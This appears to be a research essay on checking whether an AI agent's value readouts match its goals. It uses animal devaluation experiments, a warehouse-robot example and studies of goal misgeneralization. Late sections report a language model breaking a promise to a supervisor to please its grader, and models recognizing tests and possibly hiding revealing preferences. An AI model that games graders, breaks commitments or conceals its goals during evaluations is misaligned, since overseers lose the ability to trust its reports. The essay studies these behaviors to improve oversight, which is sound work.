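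In this model, however, the speed of learning is proportional to m². A rat with m = 0.2 learns a hundred times more slowly than one with m = 2, so training near the ideal level may leave V close to 0. Van Swieten and Bogacz use this to explain why the rats in Cone's experiment showed no dopamine response to the cue. When an animal becomes depleted, the cue's value can therefore reverse or stay near zero, depending on how far from balance the animal was during training.

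Designers could build an artificial agent that works in a similar way. *Reward Bases* describes a learner that keeps a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by its present needs, much like Byrnes's sum of separate values. An observer who read the stored values correctly but used outdated weights would misjudge what the agent would now pursue.

### Wanting more than one expects to like

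The κ model also covers desires that exceed the pleasure a person expects. Berridge uses "wanting" in quotation marks for the pull of a reward or its cue. He distinguishes it from a considered desire and from "liking", the pleasure of the reward. Repeated heavy use of drugs such as cocaine can make the brain's dopamine systems lastingly more reactive. In the model, this raises κ for drug cues without changing the learned values. If a person has learned a value of 2 for a drug and κ is 5, the pull is 10, although the person still predicts a pleasure of 2.

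Zhang and colleagues tested part of this in rats that had learned to expect two cues in a row, then sugar. They gave some of the rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waited a month. The formula predicts a larger pull only for the second cue, which comes just before the sugar. With r at 1 and γ at 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 3 raises the second cue's value from 1 to 3. The first cue has no immediate reward for κ to multiply, so its value stays at 0.9. Neurons in the ventral pallidum did respond more strongly to the second cue, from its first presentations, but not to the first cue or the sugar. An extra dose of amphetamine just before the test increased the effect.

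This supports the model only if the second cue has the strongest pull, as its authors acknowledge. The rats did poke their noses into the sugar dish much more often during that cue than during the first. In related experiments, injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens made rats press harder for sugar while a sugar cue was on, but not between cues.

The pull fades within about a minute after the cue disappears. An addict in a quiet office may honestly predict little pleasure from a drug and intend to avoid it, then go looking for it after passing the street where he used to buy it. Berridge also describes cocaine users who, under some conditions, worked for doses too weak for them to feel. A readout based on predicted pleasure, or one taken when no cue was present, would be too low in both cases.

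An AI agent would have the same problem only if something adjusted the critic's values before the agent used them to choose. The steering subsystem in Byrnes's hypothetical AGI could do this.

### How one change can reverse a ranking

Even a single outdated value can mislead an observer about two outcomes. Suppose a robot's critic learned values of 10 for deliveries to bay 3, 4 for deliveries to bay 5, and 6 for returning crates to the depot, when those were the rewards. All three places are equally far away, and a planner with up-to-date information now makes the choices. The table compares the critic's values with the planner's after each of two possible changes.

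| Outcome | Critic's value | Planner's value if bay 3 falls to 2 | Planner's value if bay 5 rises to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Depot | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bay 5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

After either change, the critic ranks bay 3 above bay 5, but the robot prefers bay 5. If bay 3's value has fallen, its readout is 8 too high. If bay 5's value has risen, its readout is 12 too low. In each case, the other bay's readout is right. An engineer who sees the robot choose bay 5 over bay 3 knows that the critic's ranking is wrong, but can't tell which readout is wrong.

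The depot's value hasn't changed, so the robot's choices between the depot and the bays can show whether bay 3's value has fallen or bay 5's has risen. The robot will choose the depot over either bay if bay 3's value has fallen, and either bay over the depot if bay 5's has risen. A smaller change might not affect its choices. If bay 3's value had fallen only to 7, the critic's value for it would be 3 too high, but the critic would still rank all three outcomes correctly.

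### What each error costs an overseer

When a readout is too high, the overseer worries about a goal that the agent has abandoned. She may spend a day investigating, or retrain the agent to remove a tendency it no longer has and disturb something else. When a readout is too low, the agent can work toward a new goal while she is looking elsewhere. A warehouse robot might leave a few parcels at the wrong bay, but a capable agent with access to important systems could do severe damage before anyone noticed.

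Let p be the probability that the agent has a particular goal, F the cost of investigating a goal that it doesn't have, and M the cost of ignoring one that it does. Counting only these costs, she should investigate if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm wastes one day of work and a missed goal causes 99 days of repairs, an overseer should investigate whenever the probability that the agent has the goal is above 1%. A false alarm can also do more harm than a missed goal. Taking a robot that delivers medicine out of service for a day might do more harm than letting it make a few pointless trips, and overseers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

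If M is high, investigating at lower readouts helps when the value of a new goal is only slightly too low. It wouldn't have helped with the salt lever. The rats were about to seize that lever, but it had the lowest learned value of the three, so someone checking them in order of value would have come to it last. To catch a change like that, she would have to watch for new needs and new information as well as high values.

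The errors also last for different lengths of time. The leftover 10 for bay 3 can remain for as long as the robot stays away, but a value that is too low can correct itself within a few deliveries if the critic is learning quickly and the new goal brings reward. An overseer who inspected the critic once a month would therefore find many leftover values for abandoned goals and few values that were too low. She might conclude that the critic is more likely to flag an abandoned goal than to miss a current one. The low values would have appeared when the robot started on something new and been corrected before her next inspection. If she used a copy of the critic saved before deployment, the value for bay 5 would stay too low however many parcels the robot took there.

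## Devaluation tests as a check on a readout

An engineer can't tell from a high readout for bay 3 whether the robot still has the bay as a goal, drives there out of habit, or has stopped pursuing it. She could find out more by making deliveries to bay 3 worth less and seeing whether the robot stops making them. But nearly any agent that keeps learning will eventually stop doing something that no longer earns a reward, so she has to lower the delivery's value without retraining the robot on the trip. Psychologists worked out how to do this with rats more than forty years ago.

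### The original experiment

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they let one group eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After several rounds, these rats ate far fewer pellets. Control rats became ill too, but not after eating the pellets, so they had no reason to avoid them. Both groups then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the controls.

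The researchers devalued the pellets away from the lever because illness right after a press could have discouraged pressing directly. If a rat has a cached value of 10 for pressing, that value stays at 10 when the rat learns to dislike the pellets somewhere else, so a rat that relied only on it would press as much as before. To press less, the rat has to combine its earlier knowledge that pressing produces pellets with its new disgust for them.

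The test has to take place without food for the same reason. If a disgusting pellet counts as a reward of −5 and the learning rate is 0.5, one pellet lowers the cached value of pressing from 10 to 2.5, and a second lowers it to about −1.3. The rat would soon stop pressing, even if it hadn't anticipated the pellets. But withholding food also teaches the rats that pressing no longer produces food. This happens in both groups, so the control rats show how much pressing would have fallen anyway.

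Researchers usually interpret lever pressing that continues after the reward is devalued as a habit. In *Investigating habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2014) write that such habits tend to form when training continues long after the rat has mastered the task, or when rewards become available at varying intervals, which loosens the connection between each press and its reward.

But a rat might also keep pressing because it is confused, or because the devaluation didn't work. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, addressed both possibilities. They trained 20 rats with two levers and two signals, each a combination of light and sound. Only the left lever delivered sucrose pellets during one signal, and only the right lever delivered the same pellets during the other. Half the rats then received lithium chloride after eating pellets on three days, and the other half received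 harmless salt water.

In the test without food, the two groups pressed about equally. Each signal still made the rats press mainly the correct lever, so they weren't confused about the task. Turner and Balleine then let the levers deliver pellets again. This time the lithium group pressed less and ate fewer of the pellets they earned, which confirmed that these rats disliked the pellets. Their dislike had not affected their pressing until the pellets arrived.

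In a second experiment, pressing during one of the two signals earned pellets on only half of that signal's appearances in the last three training sessions. Devaluation then reduced pressing during that signal, but not during the one that had always given the animals a chance to earn pellets. The same animals were apparently working for pellets during the first signal and pressing out of habit during the other. An engineer who tests one of the robot's routes to bay 3 therefore shouldn't assume that the result applies to the others.

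### Incentive learning

Even an animal that acts on the value of its food may not adjust at once when that value changes. In later experiments, rats learned to press for pellets while hungry and were tested when well fed. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets while well fed. Likewise, rats that became hungrier after training pressed more only if they had eaten the food while hungry. An animal may have to experience an outcome in its new state before its actions change. Psychologists call this incentive learning. It could be why, in some of the studies that Robinson and Berridge cite, rats newly depleted of salt didn't work for it until they had tasted it again.

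An artificial agent might have a similar limitation, as Byrnes's cocaine example suggests. A robot could store a new truck schedule in a component that doesn't influence where it drives. If the engineer only uploads the schedule and the robot keeps driving to bay 3, she can't conclude that it does so out of habit.

She could instead put the robot at the door of bay 3 with a parcel, let it hand the parcel over, and give it a reward of 0. After enough repetitions, the critic's value for the door drops from 10 to about 0. The robot never makes the trip during these repetitions, so the corridor and the shelf should keep their old values. A robot that relies on those values will still set off for bay 3, but one that plans as far as the handover won't. If the critic is a neural network, she should check the corridor's value immediately after the devaluation to see how much of the route she has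 accidentally retrained.

### What happens when the devaluation fails

Tests in people provide some evidence that sensitivity to devaluation reflects planning. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play a game for gold and silver coins. Like the task that Morris and Cushman adapted, the game could distinguish planning with a model from reliance on cached values. Each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the researchers told participants that the container for one type of coin was full, so more coins of that type would be worthless. They had already begun to hide the results of choices, so participants couldn't learn from them.

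For the manipulation check, participants had four seconds to collect any coins from a display of both types. The researchers then compared how often participants paid to play for the worthless coins and for the others. Participants who had relied more on a model during the game were better at stopping when only worthless coins were available. How strongly they had followed recent rewards had no detectable effect on whether they stopped.

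The devaluation in this study was easy to understand, but many human studies have used food, which is harder to devalue. In an influential experiment, Tricomi and coworkers taught people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one snack until it no longer appealed to them. People who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing. Three later studies failed to find this difference. In two of them, one by Gera and coworkers and one that Pool and coworkers ran in several laboratories, most participants barely adjusted their pressing after either amount of training. Both teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to produce habits, so further training would add little.

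Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew that nobody would force them to eat what they earned and that they could save it for later. Some may also have stopped eating before they were full because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment quickly. If so, the participants were pursuing a goal that the experimenters thought they had removed.

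The team therefore repeated the task with money. Each of two abstract images signaled that a certain key could earn a certain prize, either a diamond or a gold bar. Both prizes added equally to the participant's payment. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. Participants then read a message announcing a crisis and warning that one of the prizes would now reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found each prize and went back to the task, which no longer delivered prizes.

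Longer training didn't make people less sensitive to the loss. A statistical method for grouping similar participants placed 71 in an outcome-sensitive group and 36 in a group that adjusted less. The sensitive group included 40 of the 52 people who had trained for three days (77%) and 31 of the 55 who had trained for one (56%). One would expect the opposite if training had produced habits.

Habit-like responding was more common in people for whom the devaluation had been weak. Those who adjusted their pressing less rated the devalued prize as more pleasant than the others did. Across all participants, the gap in ratings correlated with the change in pressing at 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalyzed the two snack studies. People whose liking for the snack had fallen less also adjusted their pressing less, with correlations of 0.20 in Pool and coworkers' data and 0.28 in Gera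 and coworkers' data. How much their hunger had fallen did not predict how much they adjusted.

The researchers also discovered a flaw in the way all three studies scored people:

adjustment = (valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

Each term is a rate of pressing. Suppose one person presses three times a second for either prize before the devaluation, and afterward presses three times a second for the valued prize and never for the devalued one. The adjustment is the change for the valued prize minus the change for the devalued prize, or 0 − (−3) = 3. A slower person who goes from 0.2 presses a second for the devalued prize to none has an adjustment of only 0.2, although both people stopped completely. For this reason, some participants who never pressed for the devalued prize after the devaluation ended up in the supposedly insensitive group.

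This is good evidence against assuming that everyone who keeps pressing is acting from habit, but it doesn't settle what happened in the snack studies. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 leave most of the differences between people unexplained, although ratings are a noisy measure of how much someone wants something. The analyses linking ratings to pressing were also exploratory. The new study had no comparison group that followed the original snack procedure, and a message about losing money may prompt more deliberation than a full stomach does. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other experiments using explicit instructions have detected habits. The larger share of sensitive people after three days of training is harder for the rival account to explain, because that account predicts that habits would already be near their maximum after one day.

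An experiment that Eder and Dignath review shows how much the success of a devaluation can depend on what happens to the outcome afterward. Participants learned to associate certain symbols with red or yellow lemonade, and learned which keys earned each one. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad. When people had to drink what they earned after each part of the test, the symbol for the bad lemonade no longer made them press more for it. When they could take the lemonade away in bottles, it was just as unpleasant, but earning it had fewer consequences. In that case, the symbol lost its effect in the first part of the test but regained it in the second.

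The test can also miss a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that people in these tasks could respond at their own pace, which gave them time to override a habit. In experiments by Hardwick and coworkers, long practice led to more habitual errors, but only when people had very little time to prepare a response. An AI agent might similarly avoid bay 3 when it has time to plan, but drive there when it has to act quickly.

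### A protocol for an artificial agent

An engineer can test a robot more thoroughly than anyone can test a rat, because she can copy it and switch off its learning. For the warehouse robot, she could proceed as follows:

1. **Baseline.** She records the readouts for bay 3 and for the crate depot. She also counts how often the robot delivers to each when its only alternative is to stay where it is. Some of the trips should begin in unfamiliar places.
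2. **Devaluation.** She lets one copy of the robot hand over parcels at bay 3 for a reward of 0, always starting at the door. A second copy makes the same number of handovers for the usual 10.
3. **Manipulation check.** She offers the first copy an immediate choice between handing over a parcel at bay 3 and returning a crate. If it still chooses the parcel, the devaluation has failed, or the robot has some reason to deliver there besides reward.
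4. **Frozen weights.** She stops all updates to the networks, and to any stored experience that could affect later trips.
5. **Test without feedback.** The robot starts at the shelf, and each trip ends before the handover, so it receives no information about the reward.
6. **Control outcome.** She tests trips to the depot in the same way, since the worth of returning a crate has not changed.
7. **Second readout.** She repeats the readouts from the first step with the same camera images.
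8. **Opposite direction.** She takes fresh copies, raises the reward for returning crates from 6 to 14, and checks whether trips to the depot and the readout for it go up.

The second copy is necessary because extra training at one door can disturb a network in ways unrelated to reward. If both copies stop going to bay 3, the lower reward isn't the reason.

The manipulation check must not rely on the readout that the engineer is testing. If she took a drop in the critic's value as proof that the devaluation had worked, she would mistake a stale critic for a failed devaluation.

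She can measure the effect on behavior by subtracting the change in the control outcome:

effect = (bay 3 before − bay 3 after) − (depot before − depot after)

Suppose a robot's deliveries to bay 3 fall from 90 in 100 trials to 20, while its deliveries to the depot fall from 80 to 75. The effect is the difference between the two drops, 70 − 5, or 65 percentage points. If deliveries to the depot had also fallen by 70, the effect would be 0, and the robot would probably have stopped working altogether. The researcher has to test the two destinations in separate trials, because if the robot had to choose between them, fewer trips to one would mean more trips to the other.

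The unfamiliar starting points help to identify what the robot has learned. Smith and Graybiel describe an old test in a plus-shaped maze, in which rats start in the south arm and learn to turn right for food in the east arm. The researchers then start them in the north arm. A rat that has learned the food's location turns left, while a rat that has learned to turn right ends up in the west arm. If a robot goes to bay 3 from new starting points, and stops doing so after devaluation, that is good evidence that the bay was a goal and that its reward mattered.

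Raising a reward is a useful addition because many kinds of disruption can make an agent do less of something, but few make it do more. It doesn't always work in people, though. In another experiment that Eder and Dignath review, participants learned to earn three currencies of equal worth. The researchers then made one worthless and doubled the worth of another. The symbol for the worthless currency lost some of its power to trigger responses, but the symbol for the doubled one gained none. The engineer should also choose an outcome that the robot pursues about half the time, because she could hardly detect an increase if it already returned 98 crates out of 100.

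### Local changes in artificial agents

Researchers have already carried out much of this procedure on AI agents, but to study planning rather than value readouts. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, modeled on experiments with people and animals. The environment has a goal at each end. Reaching the first earns a reward of 4 and reaching the second earns 2, so an agent should learn to head for the first from most places.

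The researchers then lower the reward at the first goal to 1 and leave the second at 2. For a while, they start the agent only in a small zone around the first goal, and leaving that zone ends the attempt, so the agent can learn about the lower reward but can't practice going anywhere else. Finally, they start it about halfway between the goals. An ideal planner would immediately go to the second goal, which now has the higher reward. An agent with cached values would keep going to the first until it had more experience outside the zone.

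In a simple grid world, a planner with a table-based model of the world switched to the better goal at once. The researchers then tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game, on a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They scored each agent by how much extra training it needed, weighted by how often it still missed the better goal. An ideal planner would score 0. MuZero scored about 2,200 training steps with its best settings and about 6,100 with its worst, compared with 7,300 for a method that uses only cached values. Another planning agent, PlaNet, never learned the original task, so the researchers couldn't classify it.

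Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) made the test stricter in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They evaluated agents while training was still confined to the zone, starting them from points all over the environment and pausing learning during each evaluation. An agent passed only if it came close to the best possible performance.

Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that had all done equally well before the reward changed. The one that passed used a model of single steps and kept updating the values of randomly chosen places, including those it hadn't visited lately. The second updated only the value of its current place, so values outside the zone never reflected the new reward. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would behave as it had before, which was no longer true.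 Wan and colleagues believe MuZero's difficulty is partly like the second planner's, because its search relies on learned values that training updates only along paths the agent has taken.

The two failed planners mostly moved back and forth and reached neither goal. They earned less than an agent with cached values, which kept collecting the reward of 1. Someone who counted only visits to the first goal would have seen a drop and might have concluded that these planners had adapted. To prevent this mistake, the protocol also counts visits to the second goal as a control outcome.

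PlaNet and a newer agent, DreamerV2, also failed when they had to control a simulated arm from camera images. Both learn their models of the world from a large store of past experience. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, examined what DreamerV2 had learned. With a large store, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the first goal, where the true reward was 1, because old experiences outnumbered new ones. With a small store, it correctly predicted 1 but forgot the reward at the second goal.

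In the first case, the devaluation had failed. An agent that expects a reward of 2.5 at one goal and 2 at the other has good reason to prefer the first, so its persistence isn't evidence of a habit. In the second case, the agent had lost track of the control outcome, much as people who fill up on one snack can lose interest in another. Checking the agent's predicted rewards revealed both problems, which its behavior alone would not have done.

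Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed the replay buffer so that each new experience replaced the oldest one nearby, not the oldest overall. DreamerV2, PlaNet and a third planning agent then all performed close to optimally. This suggests that the earlier failures came mainly from outdated information rather than an inability to plan. The tasks were small, with goals about 25 actions away in the arm task, and only the rewards changed, not the routes.

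The timing of a test also matters. In one grid world, agents with large ordinary stores of experience adapted for a while. They had enough new experience to correct their estimate of the reward at the first goal, and enough old experience to retain what they had learned about the second. Their performance then declined as the old experience disappeared. An engineer who tested such an agent only once could conclude that it adapts or that it doesn't, depending on when she ran the test. She should instead test copies frozen at several points after the devaluation.

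### Changing what a language model believes

Outcomes are harder to devalue for a language model, because they are often less concrete than a delivery and the model's rewards stop after training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs instead. They wanted to know whether a model tries to do what its users and developers want or what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Usually the same answer serves both aims, so ordinary behavior can't distinguish them.

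The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way around. The documents never described how a model behaves, so the copies had nothing to imitate. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

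gap = rate when graders want comprehensions − rate when users want them

Here "rate" means the share of answers that contain comprehensions. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers had to assign opposite preferences to the two parties because, when they had changed models' beliefs about only one party, the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so their behavior didn't show whom they were trying to please.

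To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it again worked for the versions trained to please graders and leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader.

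They also applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using the tool. The documents for one copy stated that graders reward finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and those for the other stated the reverse. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

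The late snapshot's honesty evidently depended heavily on what it believed graders would reward. An observer who got a high readout for honesty from this model, in a setting where honesty seemed to be rewarded, could have badly overestimated how firmly it would stay honest. The experiment didn't include such a readout, but one could take it before and after the change in beliefs, as in the protocol for the robot.

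Training on documents is less precise than telling a robot about one reward, because it changes the model's weights and may have made honesty more prominent in general. Both copies of the early snapshot broke their promises less often than the original model had. Comparing the two copies largely removes this problem, because both read about honesty. Models also sometimes failed to use an implanted belief during a task even though they could state it correctly when asked, so a quiz is too weak a manipulation check. If the gap is small, the model may be indifferent to the grader, or it may not have recalled the belief during the task. The finding that the gap grows during training comes from a single training run.

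### Final goals and recognized tests

One objection to devaluation tests is that information may not be able to devalue a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. Suppose training has given the robot the final goal of delivering parcels to bay 3. Learning that these deliveries no longer earn reward gives it no reason to stop, just as learning that nobody will pay them for child care gives parents no reason to abandon their children. The robot would keep driving to the bay, and the engineer might mistake its most important goal for a habit.

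She can partly solve this by changing the route as well as the reward. A robot that goes to bay 3 for the reward should stop when it learns that the reward has gone. A robot with any goal that requires reaching the bay should look for another route when it learns that the usual corridor no longer leads there. Psychologists run a similar test by breaking the connection between an action and its outcome, and a habit should persist then too. If the robot ignores the news about the reward but takes a new corridor to the bay, its high readout was right.

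The manipulation check can help if it measures what the robot knows separately from what it chooses. A robot may correctly predict a reward of 0 for a delivery to bay 3 and still choose to make one when it is at the door and has an alternative. In that case, the robot has learned about the change in reward but still prefers the delivery.

To make a final goal less attractive, the engineer would probably have to alter the agent itself. In an agent with Byrnes's separate critics, she could find out which plans depended on one part of the reward by setting that part's weight to zero in a copy and seeing which plans the copy dropped. But the altered copy no longer has the original's goals, so its indifference to bay 3 wouldn't mean that the original was indifferent too. The method of Højmark and colleagues has a related limit, since it doesn't distinguish a model that seeks a grader's approval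 for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being modified.

Another objection is that a capable model may recognize the test and adjust its behavior. A warehouse robot with no concept of being tested doesn't pose this problem, but language models do. When Højmark and colleagues put the conflicting preferences directly into a prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap, and GPT-5.5 also took the conflict for a test and wrote code in the style users preferred. All three looked loyal to users or developers, but the first was trying to please a grader.

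This is partly why the researchers used documents instead of prompts. They found no clear case of a model doubting the implanted beliefs, but they warn that more capable models might notice the change and suppress behavior that would reveal their preferences. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the model could recognize it each time. An engineer could make the devaluation look like an ordinary event, such as a full container or a revised schedule, and compare the results with the model's behavior in real work, though a model that hides a goal during every test could still pass.

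A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't undermine all results equally. A model that wanted to look trustworthy would have had little reason to break its promise 87% of the time, so that result is hard to explain as an attempt to impress the researchers. If the late snapshot had kept its promise in both conditions, it might have been honest or might have realized that someone was checking.

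## Interpreting a disagreement between readout and behavior

After a devaluation test, the engineer knows whether the readout for bay 3 fell and whether the robot now makes fewer trips there. If the two disagree, either one could be misleading, even though she can see the trips for herself. They can also agree by accident. The table gives the main explanations for each result and the test she should run next.

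| Readout | Trips to bay 3 | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | The robot went there for the reward, and the readout reflects its change of goal. Or the extra training disrupted critic and actor together. | Check the readout and trips for the depot, then raise the reward for crates and see whether both go up. |
| Falls | Continue | The robot drives there out of habit. Or it wants to reach the bay for some reason besides the reward. Or the devaluation changed the critic but not whatever selects the actions. | Close the usual corridor and see whether the robot finds another way. |
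| Stays high | Fall | The value is stale and no longer guides the robot. Or the readout responds to something other than the worth of a delivery. Or the robot has recognized the test. | Compare the readout with the reward the robot really collects from the same place, before and after the change, and watch the robot in ordinary work. |
| Stays high | Continue | The devaluation failed, as it did with DreamerV2. Or the robot still has the goal. Or it has a habit and a stale value at the same time. | Repeat the manipulation check, then close the usual corridor. |

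### How the method affects the result

How the engineer lowers the delivery's worth partly determines which row of the table applies to her result. Unrewarded handovers at the door lower the critic's value for the door whatever the robot's goal is, so the value for the shelf is more informative. A new schedule that the critic doesn't receive can't change its values until the robot makes more trips.

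In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation test for AI agents. The experimenter can either set the reward to zero in a separate phase without mentioning it or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The choice could matter even if both methods seem to work. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people got a shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person get one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly to be consciously perceived, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. Telling an agent about a devaluation might similarly affect the part that selects its actions but not the part an observer reads, or the other way around.

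If the trips continue, habit is only one possible explanation. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that goal-directed control, habit or a mixture of the two can produce the same action. The robot might also not know what its trips lead to. Schulz and Scheuber discuss this possibility for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one study, these patients more often kept responding for outcomes after researchers told them the outcomes were worthless, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Their habits may be too strong, or their goal-directed control may be too weak.

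To separate these explanations in an AI agent, Schulz and Scheuber propose training one copy briefly and another at length, testing whether each has learned which outcome each action produces, and switching off the pathway that links a cue directly to a response. An agent with overly strong habits should persist only after long training, have learned the outcomes, and adjust once the pathway is off. An agent with weak goal-directed control should persist after either amount of training, have learned less about the outcomes, and persist even with the pathway off. Switching off the pathway works as a test only if an engineer can tell the agent's two systems apart.

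Language models need an additional control because their training text describes how people with habits behave, and a model could persist simply because that text makes persistence a likely continuation. Schulz and Scheuber suggest describing the training history to an untrained copy. If this copy also persists, the experimenter can't tell the effect of the training from the effect of reading about it.

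A readout can stay high without being stale. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* describes critics for language models that distinguish one response from another but fail to track changes in value within a response. If the engineer's critic has this problem, its readout may be the same before and after an event that should change the value. She can check by making a change whose effect she already knows, such as taking away the robot's parcel, and seeing whether the readout moves.

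A readout can also fall for reasons other than a loss of interest, as Naderi and colleagues found when they added pickaxes to their Crafter agent's inventory. Shan and colleagues suggest that ordinary critics become less reliable as the actor moves away from where its training began, so readouts may drift even if no outcome has changed. The control copy of the robot helps the engineer detect this drift.

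### Mistaken beliefs

Behavior can be just as hard to interpret, because an agent that heads the wrong way may represent its goal's location incorrectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids with walls. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its activations. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% on average would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves, but many of the errors may have come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

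The researchers could read the map more easily than they could use it to control the model. They replaced activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, and the model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had been reading, had no effect. If the engineer finds a high probe readout for bay 3 while the robot drives elsewhere, she may be reading a copy of the information that the robot isn't using.

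### A critic that valued the wall

A critic's values can fail to match the actor's behavior even when no reward has changed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

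They then averaged the critic's output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also examined which parts of the image most influenced the output, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Someone who took contrast readouts from this critic would correctly conclude that the agent had little interest in coins, and might also conclude that it wanted to be at the wall.

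To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the agent had been pursuing what its critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran straight through in all 114 cases. In a typical run, the critic's output peaked just before the wall and dropped as the agent went past.

The critic's values weren't stale, because a high value for an end without a coin had never been correct. The coin was worth 10 throughout, and every training level had a coin at its end. The agent had also never been past the wall, so training had not taught the actor whether to stop there. In training, "keep going right" and "get to the wall" had always led to the same place. The actor seems to have learned something close to the first, and the critic something close to the second.

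Further training could have brought the readout and the behavior closer together. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 at the wall and 7 just beyond it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and no reward, the temporal-difference error for stepping through is 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 9 = −2.7, which would make that step less likely next time. But learning was switched off, so the drop in the critic's value did not affect the actor.

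"Going right" may not have been a goal in the sense of an outcome the agent would reach by unfamiliar routes. The levels varied, but a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles could have got the agent through them. A better test would be a level where the agent had to go left first to reach the right-hand end. The researchers' maze experiment provides stronger evidence of a goal. They trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent still went to the corner, and it couldn't have got there by repeating one sequence of moves because every maze had a different layout.

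Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) helps explain why agents don't learn the difference between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level when such levels are too rare. Standard training optimizes average reward. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end and misses the coin in that level still averages 9.99 out of 10. Training therefore does little to correct the agent, and a critic can keep a similar error for just as long.

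### Collecting more keys than there are chests

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

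Suppose this agent had a perfectly accurate critic that gave no value to a key once there were enough for every chest. The readout for surplus keys would be zero even while the agent was chasing them. As a measure of the agent's current goal, that would be too low, like a cached value for salt in a newly depleted rat. But here the critic would be right about the reward, and the agent's behavior would reflect the old conditions.

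Arghal and colleagues saw a milder attraction to keys in a model that had not been trained with rewards in their grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. An observer might mistake these detours for the effect of an earlier reward.

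### Judging a source useless and using it anyway

Language-model agents can also keep taking an action after correctly judging that it no longer helps. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required two facts, a search tool and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool had failed, so every search returned a paragraph for a different question. After each result, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy whether the result was useful, and then discarded the copy, so the agent continued without seeing that exchange.

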